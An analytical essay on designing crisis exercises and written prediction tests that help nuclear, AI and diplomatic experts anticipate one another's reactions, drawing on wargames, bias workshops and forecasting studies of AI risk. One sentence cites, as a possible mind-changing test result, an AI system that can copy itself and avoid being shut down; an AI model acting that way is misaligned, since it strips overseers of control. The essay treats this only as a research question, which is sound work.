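Members of an expert group can meet for years and still misjudge how the others would react to an alarm. An exercise can reveal these errors by having the experts act as officials in an invented crisis while the organizers record what each believes as news arrives. Short written tests before and after the exercise show whether the experts have become better at judging one another.

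### Geneva and Washington

In the closest recent example, the Institute for Security and Technology gathered diplomats, policy experts and technologists in Geneva on February 18, 2026, to play out a crisis among four fictional nuclear-armed countries. The crisis began when damage to undersea cables cut off the internet and secure military communications. More equipment failed with each turn, for various reasons, and the players received incomplete and unreliable reports.

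Once the players could no longer tell sabotage from accident, they looked for unusual ways to reach the other governments. They considered social media and public speeches, but these raised new doubts about who was sincere. Messages through a third country or an official envoy were easier to trust but could take too long. The institute's early findings were that a crisis moves much faster than leaders can check what they hear, and that leaders without reliable lines of communication act on assumptions.

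These lessons are plausible, but the game's design limits what anyone can conclude. Before it began, the players heard talks on how new technology could undermine crisis communications, which is a good way to teach but probably made them quicker to suspect deception. The institute does not mention a round in which the lines worked, so nobody can tell how much the failures changed the players' decisions. The institute also promotes its own backup network, CATALINK, and a crisis in which ordinary lines fail is bound to make a backup look necessary.

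The institute's Washington workshop in April 2025 covered how new AI in NC3 would change strategic stability and deterrence over the next five years. The organizers handed out a primer on NC3 to address gaps in understanding, which they could also have measured. If everyone had first spent ten minutes writing down what NC3 includes and which parts already use AI, the organizers would have had a record of what each community got wrong. Repeating the task at the end would have shown which errors the workshop corrected.

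The primer is still a good source of scenarios. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, it concentrates on early warning, the software that gives commanders a picture of events, and changing targets as new intelligence arrives. The primer describes these as the areas where AI use and risk are likely to be greatest.

### An exercise built around one fact

A scenario for all three communities should depend on a technical fact that only one of them would know. Suppose a country's warning software reports "probable jamming" of two radars during a dispute. The engineers know that since last month's update, the software has applied this label to any gap in the data. In fact, a damaged cable caused the gap. Each community sits in its own room with one page of facts.

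| Room | What its page says | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | The software reports probable jamming, which often comes before an attack | The president's adviser by telephone; the software company in writing, with a ten-minute delay |
| AI | The software calls any gap in the data "probable jamming" | Nobody, until someone asks a question |
| Diplomatic | The rival's coast guard says a ship dragged its anchor across a cable | The defense ministry in writing, with a twenty-minute delay |

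The organizers should check beforehand that the engineers' fact changes what people would do. They can show the scenario to a few people who won't be playing and give only half of them the fact. If both halves would do the same thing, the scenario needs a different fact.

The rooms should communicate only as their real counterparts could. A controller carries the written messages, delays each one as long as a real office would, and keeps a timestamped copy. The wording of a question can decide the outcome. If the nuclear room asks "Is the software working?", the engineers can truthfully answer yes. They will explain the label only if someone asks what makes the software report jamming. The controller can also insert a forged message. The Institute for Security and Technology recalls that a Russian prankster posing as the UN secretary-general got through to Poland's president.

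At the end of each turn, every player writes on a card how likely it is that an attack is under way, what they would do next, what they think the other rooms believe, and what evidence they have. They should do this before they talk, because in a workshop on bias that Pogrebna and Paul describe, decisions often followed whoever spoke most confidently.

The question about evidence is easy to leave out, but people can hold a strong belief without being able to say what supports it. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, report that senior American officials in several closed sessions could not name a Chinese AI program behind their fears about stability. Some of them may have been protecting secrets. Players in an invented crisis have no secrets to protect, so a blank answer on the card is easier to interpret.

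The debriefing should take at least as long as the game. The organizers lay out the cards and messages in order, find the point at which the engineers' fact stopped moving, and ask whether it never arrived or arrived and someone misread it. Then the players discuss what they still disagree about. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about arguments over AI risk, sorts such disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In this scenario the players might disagree about:

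- whether software that did what its designers intended can have "malfunctioned" (definitional)
- whether the cable was already broken when the alarm sounded (factual)
- whether waiting an hour would have tempted the rival to attack (causal)
- how much risk of losing missiles is worth accepting to avoid launching by mistake (moral)

A glossary would settle only the first of these.

### The prediction test

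A written test can cover a dozen events in half an hour, while an exercise covers a single scenario. Each community answers the questions and then predicts how the other two answered. Suppose one question describes a rival's satellite moving close to a warning satellite, and 70 percent of the nuclear experts say they would read this as an attack. If the AI researchers predict 30 percent, their error is 40 percentage points. If they predict 60 percent after the exercise, their error has fallen to 10 points.

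| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts who would read the event as an attack | 70% | 70% |
| What AI researchers predict that share to be | 30% | 60% |
| **Prediction error** | **40 points** | **10 points** |
| AI researchers who would read the event as an attack | 20% | 25% |
| **Disagreement about the event** | **50 points** | **45 points** |

Most of the AI researchers still think the nuclear experts are too quick to see an attack, but they now know how a warning crew would probably react. An engineer who knows this would call the command center before testing software that steers satellites.

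Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a similar method called reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters predict one another's judgments. It is meant for questions whose true answers may not be known for decades. Predictions of how another group answered can be checked against that group's answers, even when nobody can check who is right about how a nuclear war would start.

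Three mistakes can distort the result. The first is to average the predictions before working out the error. If the true figure is 70 percent, and half the AI researchers predict 40 percent while the other half predict 100, their average is correct although every one of them is wrong by 30 points. It is better to average the sizes of the individual errors.

People can also lower their error by learning to guess near 50 percent. Someone who always answers 50 percent would be off by only 20 points on the satellite question. The test therefore needs questions with widely different answers. If the true shares on four questions are 70, 10, 90 and 40 percent, always guessing 50 gives an average error of 27.5 points, and a group that has learned something should do clearly better than that.

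The other difficulty is that a small group may not represent its field. Suppose 70 percent of all nuclear experts would see an attack, and an organizer invites ten of them at random. In about three out of ten such groups, the share who see an attack would differ from 70 percent by at least 20 points. A 10-point prediction error could therefore easily be due to chance. Organizers can either ask players to predict the answers of the specific people in the other room, or survey fifty or more experts outside the exercise and ask players to predict their answers.

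A few questions of this kind already have answers. Ellison and colleagues, writing for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, asked 25 specialists in strategic stability, deterrence and disarmament to score five technologies from 1 to 5 by their effect on stability. The specialists came from Europe, North America, Asia and South Africa. The study reports the share who scored a technology 4 or 5 for a particular military task.

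| Task | AI | Hypersonic missiles | Space systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike | 24% | 68% | 62% |
| Disrupting an enemy's targeting and its analysis of attacks | 66% | 16% | 81% |
| Deceiving an enemy's surveillance | 52% | 4% | 38% |

An organizer could ask AI researchers to predict the first column. Anyone who expects nuclear experts to worry mainly about AI guiding a surprise attack would be wrong, because these specialists worried more about AI confusing the people who analyze warnings. The survey is a rough target because it covered only 25 people, so one changed answer would move a figure by at least four points. Some of them probably skipped questions, since 66 percent of 25 is not a whole number. The survey also asked about technologies in general, not about how anyone would interpret a particular event.

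### Whether discussion changes experts' minds

Studies of AI risk offer the best evidence on whether the communities will end up agreeing about the events themselves, and that evidence is discouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which specialists debated superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament had about 170 participants and 59 questions. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with people of their own type, and finally debated and forecast again in mixed groups.

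Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change the views of either specialists or superforecasters. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster. The two groups disagreed much less about extinction through nuclear weapons.

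The people most worried about AI also overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk, the kind of error that a prediction test measures. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody can soon prove them wrong. Judgments about nuclear war cannot soon be proved wrong either, so the same habit may be common among nuclear experts.

The institute then ran a study with fewer people and more time. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were worried about one to discuss whether AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, by 2100. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe eight weeks of online debate and about 35 moderated video calls in which each person had to summarize the other's view. The median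 skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. That reduction overstates the effect of the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

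Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. At the end, members of each side wrote down the other's three best arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the lists mostly matched. There were some omissions, and a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* pointed out that the skeptics had left out the worried side's argument that humanity survives only if many things go right. Some participants also felt that the other side had misunderstood them. A stricter test would mix unsigned summaries from both sides and ask people to pick out the ones their own side had written. If they could not, the other side would have understood them well.

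The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether testers would find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap. Theoretical arguments rarely moved the skeptics, who said a real demonstration would. An exercise should therefore let nuclear staff watch the software mislabel a gap in its data, rather than hear from an engineer that it could.

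Exercises may do better than these studies suggest, because a fact about a software label should be easier to accept than a forecast for 2100. Newer evidence is mixed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked on joint studies with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent gave complicated answers, some saying they now knew better when each side's theory held.

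*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that 60 percent of newcomers thought AI more dangerous after an event at Harvard, and none thought it less dangerous. The few self-described experts who changed their minds all came to think it less dangerous. People also became more confident, including those whose estimates stayed the same. An exercise full of junior staff could therefore produce large changes that would not occur among experienced officers. Players' reports that they understand the other communities better are weak evidence that they do, because confidence can rise without accuracy improving.

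### Training people to notice bias

Some misreadings come from habits of thought that a technical briefing will not correct. Pogrebna and Paul describe a European Leadership Network workshop that identified seven such biases. Its players included former military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers. The table pairs each bias with a possible drill, but the workshop did not test these drills.

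| Bias | How it came up | A drill |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Players felt that "we know where the red lines are" | Write the red lines down and compare them with the rival team's |
| Assuming bad faith | Many expected friendly signals to be tricks before the game began | One player, a different one each turn, argues that the signal is genuine |
| Seeing only one's own side as defensive | Players called their own moves cautious and the same moves by a rival provocative | Rate a move before learning who made it |
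| Perceptual bias | Players thought leaders would fill gaps in the data with what they expected | List what is missing before interpreting the rest |
| Deference to the group | Objecting seemed costly once a consensus had formed | The most junior person speaks first |
| Overconfidence | Players thought AI advice that fitted a leader's expectations would win easy acceptance | Write an estimate before seeing the software's |
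| Worst-case thinking | Several players thought hesitation could be as dangerous as aggression | Propose at least one option that buys time |

The workshop's most useful result for training people to use AI is that players welcomed the software's output when it agreed with them and tended to set it aside when it did not. Few groups described stopping to ask what the model assumed, what its data lacked, or how they would notice an error. A course could require trainees to stop and ask these questions before acting on a model's advice. It could also include some cases in which the model is right and the players are wrong, because trainees may otherwise learn only to distrust it.

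Each group played the same crisis three times. The first round had only diplomacy, intelligence reports and discussion. The second added forged videos, AI-generated misinformation and cyberattacks. In the third, software also warned players at points where bias might enter, without telling them what to do. The format works well for teaching because people can compare their own decisions across rounds.

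The workshop is a poor test of whether the warnings work, because every group got them last, after playing the crisis twice. Practice alone could make decisions better in the third round, even if the warnings did nothing. A better test would give half the groups the warnings in the second round and the other half in the third, with a new crisis each round. Pogrebna and Paul report what the players thought of the rounds but no scores, so the workshop is better evidence of which biases people recognize than of how to reduce them.

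### Good results that mislead

After a day together, players from all three communities may use the same words and appear to agree. In the jamming scenario, they might all conclude that "the warning was unreliable". The nuclear staff could mean that they would wake the president and mention their doubts, the engineers that they would switch the software off, and the diplomats that they would call the rival. The organizers therefore have to ask each player what they would do next, as they do when testing a glossary entry.

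Another problem is that players may recognize the event a scenario is based on. Many nuclear staff would recognize the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident even with the country names changed, and would call the rocket harmless for that reason. Organizers who use historical events should change the facts enough that the well-known answer is sometimes wrong. Players at a workshop on misperception will also expect the alarm to be false, so some scenarios should contain a real attack to show whether players have learned only to doubt every alarm. Language models could fill empty seats cheaply, but a score against a model doesn't measure whether officers and engineers understand each other.

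Few players will admit they would launch too early, and officials may hide how they would really react, especially from a rival country. The test therefore works best within one government or among former officials. Between rivals, a low error may mean only that each side has learned the other's official line.

The effect also has to last. If the prediction error falls from 40 points to 10 on the day of the exercise but climbs back to 30 within six months, the players have kept only a third of their gain. A retest with new questions after three to six months, by secure email if necessary, would detect this at little cost. Where warning crews change often, the organizers should also test new members, because a crisis will involve whoever is on shift.

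A comparison group is also necessary, because people learn from the news. If a widely reported false alarm cuts the error of people who never attended from 40 points to 30, then the exercise accounts for only 20 points of the players' 30-point improvement. Programs with more applicants than places can use the people they reject as a comparison group. The Andrew Carnegie accelerator turned away more than 70 people in its first year and could have emailed a few questions to those willing to answer. The rejected applicants were probably less experienced than those accepted, so a fairer method is to pick the strongest candidates first and fill the last places by lottery. The organizers can then compare the lottery's winners with its losers.
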